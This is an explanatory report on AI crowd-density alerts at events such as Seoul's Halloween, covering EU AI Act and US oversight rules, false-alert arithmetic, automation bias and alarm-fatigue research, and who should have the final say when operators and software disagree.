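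On the night, the authorities restricted traffic on Itaewon's main road from 10.40 p.m., which gave pedestrians more space. They did so after assessing the size of the crowd, according to The Straits Times' *Costumes, drug scare and tributes to victims mark Halloween weekend in Seoul* (2026). The newspaper does not explain whether the authorities relied on an automated alert, the live pictures or reports from the street.

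By Halloween 2026 Seoul had 361 crowd-measuring cameras in 14 districts. The Korea Times' *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* (2026) reports that the system would automatically alert the city, police and fire command centres at 5 to 6 people per square metre. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Never again* (2026) describes this as the highest level. That is late for a first warning, since the flow in the film of the Mina disaster collapsed once local density passed 6, and Seoul's own drill had started its loudspeakers at 3. The threshold makes sense only if staff are already responding to the lower levels.

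In Yongsan, the borough that contains Itaewon, staff check crowd alerts before responding. The borough combines camera readings with other data, including the number of passengers arriving by subway. When a threshold is passed, control-room staff review the live pictures and then arrange a response, according to The Korea Times' *Yongsan to deploy 2,550 personnel in Itaewon* (2026). Staff also use the cameras to check any alert from the interior ministry's separate system, as 세계일보's *핼러윈 안전관리 총력”…용산구, AI CCTV 218대 가동* explains. They could dismiss an alert as false at this point, but there is no public information on how often that happens.

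The weekend passed without a major incident. Authorities restricted traffic on the main road through Itaewon from 6 p.m., more than four and a half hours earlier than the year before, and police separated people walking in opposite directions. Trains skipped Itaewon station from 11.47 p.m. until the end of service. HeadTopics' *이태원·홍대 핼러윈, 최대 13만명 인파 몰려…참사 4주기 애도 속 안전 관리* gives 11.59 as the time of the last train, which would mean the station was skipped for only 12 minutes. But the article also swaps the crowd figures for Itaewon and Hongdae, so that time may be wrong too.

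No account connects the skipped stops to an automated alert. The official estimate for Itaewon was 30,000 to 32,000 people both at 9 p.m. and just after midnight, so the district's total doesn't explain the timing of the order to skip stops. A local density reading, a report from the platform or a judgement about people still on their way may have prompted it.

In Hongdae, a public display already read "very crowded" in the late afternoon, when about 110,000 people were in the district, according to 유, in *기억해줘 뭉클"…축제 속 추모 이어진 '주말 핼러윈'*. The previous year's peak was also 110,000, according to 김 (2026), in *핼러윈 앞두고 홍대 찾은 오세훈…인파 안전관리 현장점검*. By 10 p.m. there were about 130,000 people, and the display still gave the same warning. The city had planned to close station entrances in an emergency, but none of the accounts of the night mentions a closure in Hongdae. Officials may not have been disagreeing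 with the display, since "very crowded" described the whole district, while decisions about closures depended on particular alleys and platforms.

### No recorded rejection of an alert

None of these cases clearly shows an automated warning leading to a closure in time. Seoul comes closest, but it isn't established that the alert prompted the order. Examples may be lacking partly because, when officials close a street early and nobody is hurt, no judge takes testimony and few reporters ask what prompted the order. O. P. Singh, a former police chief of the Indian state of Haryana, told Hindustan Times that the authorities should publish a review of every near miss as well as every incident. Until they do, the known cases will be mostly failures and won't be enough to tell how often alerts work.

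Cases where the person giving a warning had no authority to act on it may be common, but they are also hard to document. The officers in Kolkata who reported the growing crowd every hour may have been unable to close the pandal, but nobody has confirmed this. At the Astroworld concert in Houston in 2021, the operations plan allowed only two people to stop the show. An inquiry has to ask specifically who was allowed to give the order, because camera footage will not show it.

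None of the cases shows an operator rejecting a system's output. At the Kumbh, the anonymous official believed the alerts and complained of having too few police. In Puri there was no density reading to reject. It isn't known whether there was an alert in Kolkata, and Seoul has not published what its staff do with the alerts they receive. The best-documented conflict was between callers in Itaewon, who described a dangerous crowd, and the police, who mostly did not respond.

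That doesn't mean operators never reject alerts. A dismissed false alert leaves no trace outside the control room, and a dismissed correct alert would embarrass the organisation that holds the record. To find such cases, investigators would need the time of each alert, the density and area it referred to, the name of the person who opened it, and the time and content of any order that followed. A handwritten logbook contains only what the staff chose to enter, so a missing entry would not prove that the software issued no alert.

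## Why do laws and standards not say who prevails?

Some laws give people the right to overrule a machine. The European Union's AI Act, for example, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, has an article on human oversight. It is less clear whether people in a control room could use such a law to settle a disagreement while a crowd is filling an alley.

A precedence rule that worked under those conditions would have to specify who may override the system or the colleague who believes it, what evidence they need, how quickly they must decide, what applies in the meantime, and who reviews the decision afterwards. The rule "a human may override the system" covers only part of the first requirement.

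### What European and American rules answer

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act article as amended in July 2026, covers high-risk systems, a legal category that carries extra duties. It requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop or sell the systems) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

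Article 14 sets a precedence rule of a kind, because an overseer who disagrees with a high-risk system can prevail over it. But the article covers what engineers must make the system allow, not when a control room should use that power or which member of staff holds it. In the earlier stadium example, the camera's density reading was lower than the steward's estimate. If Article 14 applied there, the operator could disregard the camera, but that wouldn't close the gate. A commander who trusted the camera could leave the gate open without breaching the article.

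The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A police force would struggle to meet the authority requirement if it gave the job to an operator who could neither halt the system nor reach a commander. But the article's next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures. The force may give the authority to the operator, the commander or somebody at headquarters, and the article does not rank them.

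Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. That duty suits a defective product, but it doesn't cover a commander who doubts a single reading and must decide what to do with the gate in the next five minutes. A stop button is of limited help too, because people keep walking towards the gate after the software stops.

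For US federal agencies, White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), replaced M-24-10 and set special requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects. An agency must have a plan to stop using such a system if it performs below an appropriate level, and must stop using it if its risks cannot be properly mitigated. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a summary for the healthcare sector, adds that the memorandum calls for human oversight, fail-safe mechanisms, and timely human review for people harmed by a decision. Agencies can waive the minimum practices, but the National Law Review notes that they must publish each waiver with a justification.

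An appeal may help someone whom an agency wrongly refused a benefit, but it would come too late to protect people in a crush. The memorandum also governs only the federal government's own use of AI, so it would not bind the organisers or the local police at a concert like Astroworld. It might apply if a federal park agency used software to count a crowd on the National Mall in Washington.

| Question | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 26: general duties | AI Act, Article 26: biometric searches by police | Vought's memorandum |
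|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may override? | The people who oversee the system | People whom the deployer chooses and gives authority | A judge, or an administrative authority with binding powers | Left to the agency, whose head can delegate responsibility for accepting risk |
| On what evidence? | No test; "any particular situation" | For suspension, reason to think the system may present a risk | Whether the search is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence | Performance below "an appropriate level" |
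| Within what time? | None given | Reports "without undue delay" | Police must request permission within 48 hours | None for a live decision |
| What applies meanwhile? | After a stop, an undefined "safe state" | The system stays suspended; no replacement named | Police may start before asking, but a refusal ends the search at once | Use stops until the agency fixes the problem; fail-safe mechanisms, according to Mondaq |
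| Who reviews it? | Nobody named | Provider and authorities receive reports; deployer keeps logs for at least six months | The courts; police also report yearly to regulators | Human review and appeal for people harmed, according to Mondaq |

The rules on biometric searches show how exact the law can be. They apply when police run recorded footage through software such as facial recognition to look for a suspect. Police need permission from a judge or a comparable authority, except when they first try to identify a suspect from objective facts. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that search. They must also record every use in the police file. For remote biometric identification in general, Article 14 bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive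 this for police, border and asylum work.

An operator who dismisses a density alert faces no such test, because Article 14 lets a single overseer disregard the output without giving a reason or consulting anyone. This difference makes sense if the main concern is wrongful arrest, since doing nothing is then the cautious choice, but in an alley filling with people it may be more dangerous than acting. Copying the biometric rule would not help either, because waiting for two people to confirm every alert would use up time the crowd may not have.

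Event plans sometimes come closer than these laws to establishing who prevails. The Astroworld plan limited who could stop the show, which answers the first question, and Seoul's plan for Halloween 2025 tied measures to density levels, which partly answers the second. Organisers can evidently write parts of a precedence rule, but neither plan, as reported, covers all five questions.

### Is a density alert high-risk at all?

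Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and a typical density alert probably isn't one. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement, but crowd safety is not an area of its own. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with worked examples. The Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026, and its website still called them a draft in September, so the examples may change.

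In the critical infrastructure category, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Squares, stadiums and festival grounds are not on this list. The draft narrows the category further, to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, and excludes software that merely supports, informs or optimises. For example, software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is high-risk, but a platform that only analyses the same traffic is not. By analogy, software that holds a crowd at a crossing by changing the signal could be high-risk if it is run by a road authority identified as critical, but a display of how many people are waiting there would not be.

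The argument for not classing warning software as high-risk doesn't account for missed events, which matter in crowd control. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of software that warns a control centre of a likely power cut. Under its reasoning, the software is not high-risk because it doesn't act by itself, it is one precaution among several, and a wrong warning doesn't cause a power cut. But operators who have come to rely on the warnings may check less often when there are none. In crowd control, even a false alert can do harm, because it may draw the nearest officers away from a real crush.

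The European Commission also classifies very similar systems differently. Software that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, although it only detects them and managers don't need it to run the bridges. Software that detects anomalies in a power grid is high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not when it "enriches" the decisions of an operator who checks the anomalies. A lawyer could probably find an example to support either classification of a density alert, but would still have to show that the crowd was in one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.

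A more plausible route to high-risk status is the Annex III entry on emergency services, which covers AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities among them. According to the European Commission, systems that predict a need for these services before anyone has called count only if they are specifically intended to decide when or where to send help. But the Commission interprets "decide" broadly in its draft. A wildfire system that gives clear recommendations on where to allocate staff is high-risk, even though it supports human decisions rather than replacing them. A system that interprets weather risks in advance, for analysts and a commander to evaluate, also falls within the category but qualifies for an exemption as preparatory work.

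A vendor might sell the same crowd counter in two versions. The basic version turns a gate red on the map at 5 people per square metre. The other also tells the police commander to send 20 officers to that gate. Under the draft's reasoning, the basic version is probably outside the category and the other is probably inside it, although neither can move a barrier and the commander may refuse the advice. Selling the counter and the recommendation as separate modules would not avoid this, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system. Promising human involvement would not avoid it either, because that doesn't change the system's purpose. Seoul's software, which automatically alerts police and fire command centres, would be close to the boundary if the city were in the EU.

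In the draft's concert example, software that reads the audience's faces, voices and movements for signs of aggression, so that guards can go to that part of the stadium, is high-risk because it infers emotions. Police software that detects running or raised arms generally isn't. The Act would therefore require human oversight and a stop button for software that detects aggression, but probably not for software that measures how tightly people are packed, even though crowding is much more closely related to how people die in crowds.

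AI can also be classed as high-risk under product law. The European Commission explains that this can happen when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment, and the draft lists rail systems among these products. Software that controls railway equipment might therefore qualify, but it is harder to include a camera that only counts people on the platform.

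### The duties have not started yet

Even providers and deployers of clearly high-risk systems do not yet have to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the article on human oversight. The summer festivals of 2027 will therefore come before these duties begin.

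The duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments postponing them entered into force on 27 July. According to a passage about banks in the draft guidelines, high-risk systems in service before the start date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. If the same exemption covers stadiums, a crowd system installed in 2026 could remain exempt for years.

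The postponement happened partly because technical standards were missing. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Such a standard could specify how an override control works or what a log must record. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

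A future standard on oversight may still not specify which officer's order prevails. Engineers can test whether a stop button works in any city, but the chain of command differs between cities. A standard could at least require the deployer to name the officer whose order prevails.

### Why nobody has filled the gap

The best-documented explanation is that the drafters chose to leave existing chains of command alone. Article 26 protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own activities. The draft guidelines note that emergency response is generally a matter for member states, whose laws designate the emergency services. Vought likewise states that all agency officials keep their existing authorities and responsibilities. A law on AI can require a working override, but other laws determine whether the police may close a private organiser's gate.

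This deference has limits, since the Act does intervene in how a police force decides when it makes police ask a judge about a biometric search. It could also have required every deployer to write down a rule for who prevails, without dictating what the rule says. And deference in Brussels or Washington doesn't explain why the cities and venues that do control the chain of command have so rarely said who prevails.

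Laws and standards may not say who prevails partly because the software is labelled advisory. If software only informs people, the human already appears to be in charge, and the question seems not to arise. This effect of the label is documented for classification under EU law, where the draft guidelines exclude merely informational software from the infrastructure category. But Article 14 of the Act recognises that advice can steer people, and warns about automation bias "in particular" for systems that provide information or recommendations. It is plausible, though only an inference, that festival planners overlooked the conflict because their software was advisory. A disagreement between a steward and a commander looks like an ordinary staff matter even when a display has caused it.

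Authority at crowd events is also divided among several organisations. In Kolkata the pandal committees, not the police, ran the entrances. At the Bengaluru stadium, the venue owns the cameras, a private company supplies the software, and police are responsible for the streets outside. The AI Act places duties on the provider and the deployer. If a stadium's system sends alerts to both its own control room and the police, each organisation may count as a deployer and appoint its own overseer. Article 26 would require both overseers to have authority but would not determine whose decision stands if one wants the gate shut and the other wants it open.

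This division between organisations may have kept rules from being written, but that is only an inference. It could equally be a reason to write one, because a stadium manager and a police commander may have no common superior within reach to settle a disagreement, as people with the same employer would. Agreement is harder when each organisation would have to give up some control, but the public accounts of these events do not describe anyone trying and failing to agree on a rule.

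Another possibility is that lawmakers and campaigners were mainly thinking about privacy. The AI Act partly supports this, because its most exact procedures protect people from wrongful identification. Vought says safeguards should protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. People debating who is watching a crowd can easily overlook what the watchers should do when it gets too dense.

But the AI Act also addresses safety. Article 14 mentions risks to health and safety before risks to fundamental rights, and Annex III covers power grids, traffic lights and ambulances. Concern about privacy may explain where the detailed procedures ended up, but not why Annex III includes a road junction and leaves out a packed square. No lawmaker is cited here as saying that privacy displaced safety, so this explanation too is inferred.

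Rare events and poor records make rules harder to write. To set a time limit for answering an alert, drafters need to know how long past responses took and how often the alerts were false. The earlier cases provide almost no such figures. The AI Act would help slightly by making deployers of high-risk systems keep automatic logs, but the minimum of six months is short. If that minimum had applied after the Kumbh crush of 29 January 2025, the authorities could have deleted the logs at the end of July 2025, and the judicial commission's findings were still pending in April 2026. The Act's duty to report risks and serious incidents also doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police.

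The poor state of the records is documented, but authorities have still made rules for rare events. Seoul set density levels and changed how it handles emergency calls after a single disaster in Itaewon. The draft guidelines justify the infrastructure category by the number of people a failure could endanger, and do not require failures to be frequent. Poor records probably explain why nobody can defend a particular threshold or time limit, but they are a weaker explanation for why nobody has named who has the final say.

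The last explanation is fear of blame. A plan might require the operator to call the commander when density reaches 4 people per square metre, and the commander to answer within two minutes. After a crush, an investigator could compare the log with the plan and name the person who was late. A vague plan makes this harder. The disciplinary recommendations in Puri show that officials have reason to worry. Several of those who criticised the response in Prayagraj and Kolkata would speak only anonymously.

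A written rule can also protect the person who follows it. A commander who closes a station at the agreed density can point to the plan if the crowd turns out to be harmless and shopkeepers complain. Without the plan, closing the station or leaving it open is the commander's personal judgement. Fear of blame could therefore lead officials to want a written rule or to avoid one, depending on whether they expect to be able to follow it. They might reasonably expect to break it if they have too few officers on the ground.

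None of the officials quoted in the accounts of these crushes cites liability as a reason for leaving out a rule, so this explanation is entirely inference. An inquiry could check it by requesting earlier drafts of an event plan, along with any legal advice, to see whether someone had proposed a precedence rule and someone else had removed it.

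## Does giving a human the last word settle the conflict?

The simplest precedence rule is that a person's decision always overrides the software's. Advisory systems, such as those in Prayagraj and Kolkata, already work this way. The rule settles whose decision stands, but it makes a crowd safer only if people tend to decide well when they disagree with the software.

There are good reasons to want a person in charge. People know things that cameras don't record. A steward can hear screaming, and a station manager may know that another full train is two minutes away. Steenkamp and de Kreek (2025), in *Reclaiming the human dimension in automated urban enforcement services*, argue that city technology pushes people out of public services, along with the judgements they make on the spot. A commander can also explain a decision to an inquiry, and may lose their job over a bad one. Closing a street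 can cut short a protest or a religious procession. A density reading doesn't show whether that is justified, so somebody has to weigh the danger against people's rights.

Some field evidence supports this view. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment in which child protection workers used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which children to investigate. The workers probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, even though its score was highly predictive. This comparison is an estimate because the algorithm never made the decisions by itself.

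Giving the operator the last word works in a control room only if the operator notices the problem, understands it, and has the time and authority to respond. The operator must also be right more often than the system when they disagree. Researchers have tested most of these conditions, but in hospitals, courts and laboratories rather than in crowd control rooms.

### Why most alerts will be false

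Suppose a festival has 100 cameras, and software checks the picture from each one every six minutes for ten hours, making 10,000 checks in total. Suppose also that the crowding is dangerous in 20 of those checks, and that the software is right 95 per cent of the time for both dangerous and harmless crowds.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous crowding | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No danger | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
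| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 518 alerts, or 3.7 per cent, are real. The general formula is:

P(danger | alert) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of checks with real danger (0.002), s is the share of dangerous crowds that set off an alert (0.95), and f is the share of harmless crowds that set one off (0.05). Because p is so small, f matters most. Cutting f to 1 per cent would leave about 100 false alerts and make 16 per cent of all alerts real. For half of alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent.

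The figures are invented, and in practice one awkward camera angle might cause a run of false alerts. But the proportion is plausible. In hospital intensive care units, 72 to 99 per cent of alarms are false, according to *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*. A vendor's claim of 95 per cent accuracy is also uninformative, because software that never raised an alert would be right in 99.8 per cent of the checks in this example.

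An operator who knew these odds should still look at every alert, because a glance at the live picture takes little time and a crush may kill people. But closing a station on every alert would mean 499 needless closures. If the operator's own check is also right 95 per cent of the time, and the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, about 18 real alerts and 25 false ones remain after the check, which raises the share of real alerts from 3.7 to about 42 per cent.

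This is a strong statistical argument for having a person check the alerts, but it depends on the software and the operator making unrelated mistakes. If glare on the lens misleads the software, it may also mislead an operator looking at the same picture. Checking alerts also does nothing about the one dangerous crowd that set off no alert.

### Will the operator notice?

After hundreds of false alerts, people may respond late or not at all. This is called alarm fatigue, and much of the evidence for it comes from intensive care. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The figure is based on nurses' reports rather than a count of ignored alarms. Figures from different hospitals are also hard to compare. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, another review,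 found 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of them questionnaires.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, are closer to a crowd control room. Their managers have tried to reduce the analysts' load by adding software that filters and ranks alerts before an analyst sees them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and other records on such tools and finds persistent gaps in testing under working conditions.

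People who handle a system's alerts sometimes do better when it gives more of them, even if more are false. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes an experiment with 78 professionals who marked faces in video. One version of the software found more of the faces than the other but also made more false detections, and the people who used it did better overall. However, a false crowd alert can have much worse consequences than a wrongly marked face, which is easy to delete.

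Earlier research often found that false alarms harmed people's performance and trust more than misses did. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) questions whether this applies generally, because most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks. A venue therefore can't take its alert threshold from this research and would have to try several settings with its own operators.

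Operators also need to notice danger when the software gives no warning. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research in which people become less likely to detect a brief signal the longer they watch for it. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* reports that one study found a 15 per cent fall in detection within half an hour of monotonous work.

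It is less certain that this happens on the job. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counted only four studies of the effect in real work. In one, radar operators searching for submarines got worse after 30 minutes and those searching for aircraft after 45, but another found no decline among 16 radar operators. Crowd operators talk on the radio and switch between cameras, so their attention may hold up better than that of a volunteer watching a blank screen.

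The rarity of dangerous crowds is more worrying. Airport staff who search X-ray images for weapons detect a smaller share of them when weapons are rare, because they become more inclined to judge a bag safe (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* summarises this research). *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, a study of security-camera monitoring, reports that in earlier experiments the biggest influence on whether people noticed an unexpected object was what they were already looking for. An operator watching for fights might therefore overlook a crowd that is slowly and quietly compressing.

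### Does the operator judge independently?

An operator who notices an alert still has to judge the crowd, and the software's figure may already have influenced that judgment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in front of them. Each time, they had to hurry on half of the images.

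The AI improved the experts' results overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without it switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry, and those with more experience relied on it less.

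Researchers measure this influence with a quantity called the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the average at about 0.3, and a study that found 0.54 among family doctors assessing cancer risk.

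In the earlier stadium example, the gate should close at 5 people per square metre. Suppose an operator first judges the density to be 5.5 and then sees 3.5 on the display. If the operator gives the display a weight of 0.3, their estimate falls to 4.9, and with a weight of 0.54 it falls to about 4.4. The gate stays open in both cases, although the operator has the last word and first thought it should close. Moving towards the display can be reasonable, because if the display and the operator are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the average is a better estimate than either figure. But the operator was supposed to check the software and is now partly repeating its estimate.

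Correcting a system also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A control room could therefore make it as quick to question a reading as to accept it.

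Automation bias is not universal, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies but not in four others, all of which tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the result, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks. Trained crowd operators may therefore resist bad advice better than the most alarming experiments suggest, although some of the pathologists gave up correct answers despite being experts.

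### Time and authority

At the imaginary festival, 518 alerts arrive in ten hours. If each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 17 hours of work, enough to occupy two operators for most of the day. The alerts would probably also arrive unevenly. The software itself may add to the workload. Participants in a control-room study, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), tended to rate the AI as additional work.

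The experiments are least informative about authority. A pathologist in a study rejects the advice by entering a different number, but a crowd operator may have to convince a commander, who then has to reach officers on the ground. The commander may even be absent, as in Puri. The override that Article 14 of the AI Act requires would not help with any of these problems.

### Who is right when they disagree?

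The human last word improves on the software only if people's good overrides outnumber, or outweigh, their bad ones. For a yes-or-no judgement the relation is simple:

team accuracy = software accuracy + share of good overrides − share of bad overrides

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were lies with help from a model that was 90 per cent accurate, and they were right 76 per cent of the time. If they had always followed the model, they would have been right about 89 per cent of the time, so in every 100 judgements the bad overrides outnumbered the good ones by about 13. With a poor model, people were right 57 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone. Showing people the model's accuracy and confidence was not enough to fix the problem.

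This is a hard test for people, who are bad at detecting lies. The study cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that combining people with AI tends to improve results where people are the better judges and worsen them where the AI is. If the same holds for crowds, who should have the last word may depend on the question. Software may well be better at counting people in a sparse square, and an experienced steward better at recognising that people can no longer move freely.

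*Man and machine* (2026), a review, reports that judges who receive algorithmic risk scores often override them. Some do better than the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately, which suggests that the better judges were using something the algorithm lacked. But people may also depart from the advice for bad reasons. In one sentencing study, the defendant's race helped predict when judges would deviate from the recommendation.

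Behaviour can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions in response to a risk tool, then later drifted back towards their old habits. An hour-long experiment would miss this. A city that tests its operators in the first week of a festival may learn little about how they will treat alerts a year later.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Whether assistance helps depends partly on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, and partly on how the person combines the AI's opinion with their own. People may treat the two opinions as independent confirmation even when both rest on the same evidence. One result is that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

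A control-room operator who agrees with the software after looking at the same picture adds little. A steward in the crowd has different evidence, and so does an operator with a second camera or the railway's passenger figures. The last word is therefore more useful if the person who has it can consult these sources before deciding.

### Who takes the blame?

Human oversight can also make it easier to introduce a bad system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight required. Green argues that the policies still make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials can promise that a human will catch the errors. In his view, this creates a false sense of security and allows vendors and agencies to shift responsibility for harm onto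 the operators.

A city could use the promise that a human has the last word to defend a crowd counter that nobody had tested in a dense crowd. The European Commission's draft exemption for software that only provides information also depends on people coping with the software's errors, and Green doubts that they can.

Green's argument doesn't show that software should prevail, because an agency whose staff can't recognise a system's errors has no better reason to let the system act alone. He wants institutions to do more of the oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the agency's case before it could adopt the system. For a crowd system, the evidence might come from a drill in which operators face realistic numbers of false alerts and a few real dangers. Public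 review could be slow, but cities usually know festival dates well in advance.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, after an accident, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure that was largely outside their control. This protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

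At Three Mile Island, the operators had the last word, and they used it to override a safety system that was working. Some aircraft designers have responded to the risk of such mistakes by letting the computer overrule the pilot in certain conditions. But the operators at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

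A crowd operator could end up in the same position. Suppose one of the 19 real alerts at the imaginary festival comes after 300 false ones, and the operator dismisses it. The log would show the operator's name next to the dismissed alert, but might not show who chose a threshold that produced hundreds of false alerts or who decided that one person could handle them all. An inquiry would need the complete record of that day's alerts to judge whether a competent person could have done better.

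Elish's concept doesn't excuse everybody in the control room. An officer who did nothing despite having a clear warning, enough staff and the power to close an entrance had real control over the outcome.

### Giving overseers powers they can use

*Keeping an Eye on AI* turns such criticisms into a list of conditions. Overseers must have the relevant information, be able to pick it out from everything else on the screen, and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and intervention must be feasible at that moment. The framework distinguishes real-time oversight from slower work on the system's design and on compliance with the rules. In its air traffic control example, each role has its own powers.

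| Role in air traffic control | What they watch | What they may do | Possible equivalent for crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line controller | One sector of airspace, continuously | Accept, change or override a recommendation; ask others to verify it; escalate | Operator responsible for one zone |
| Supervisor | Several sectors and the controllers' workload | Override recommendations; move work between controllers; switch systems on or off | Head of the control room |
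| Safety engineers and developers | Logs of errors and rejected recommendations | Find causes; retrain or redesign the system | The city's technical staff and the vendor |
| Compliance staff | Audits and incident reports | Demand evidence; suspend a system | A safety regulator or auditor |

The last column is an adaptation, since the framework doesn't discuss crowds. Under such a scheme, an operator who doubts one reading can set it aside without switching off the software for the whole city. If alerts from several zones turn out to be false, the supervisor may see a pattern that no single operator could. The supervisor can also address the lack of time by moving staff to an overwhelmed operator.

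*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), a related proposal from cyber defence, would use data the platform already collects to estimate each person's cognitive load and send decisions accordingly. Without such a measure, a schedule may not account for reviewers getting tired.

To keep staff alert to rare events, airport software inserts recorded images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and tells staff afterwards whether they found them. This makes targets less rare, gives staff feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. A control room could do the same with recorded film of dangerous crowds, as long as every test ended before anyone sent officers to the scene. It could also ask operators to write down their own estimate of crowd density during routine checks before they see the software's. That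 would preserve an independent judgement and, over a season, show which estimate was right when the two differed.

Calibrating people's trust in the AI better might also help, but perhaps not by much. In the simulations in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a rule that adjusted how far people trusted the AI recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was strong and almost none when it was weak.

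The 2026 framework has had only a feasibility test. Its developers filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding such a gap before an accident is useful, but the exercise did not measure whether the framework prevents harm.

It also leaves part of the conflict between people unresolved. In the air traffic example, controllers and supervisors may both disable a malfunctioning system, but supervisors decide when to switch systems on and off. The framework lists unclear responsibility between the two as a risk but doesn't specify who prevails if they disagree. A city that adopted it would still need a written rule for whose decision stands when an operator dismisses an alert that the supervisor believes.

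## When should a system be allowed to act without consent?

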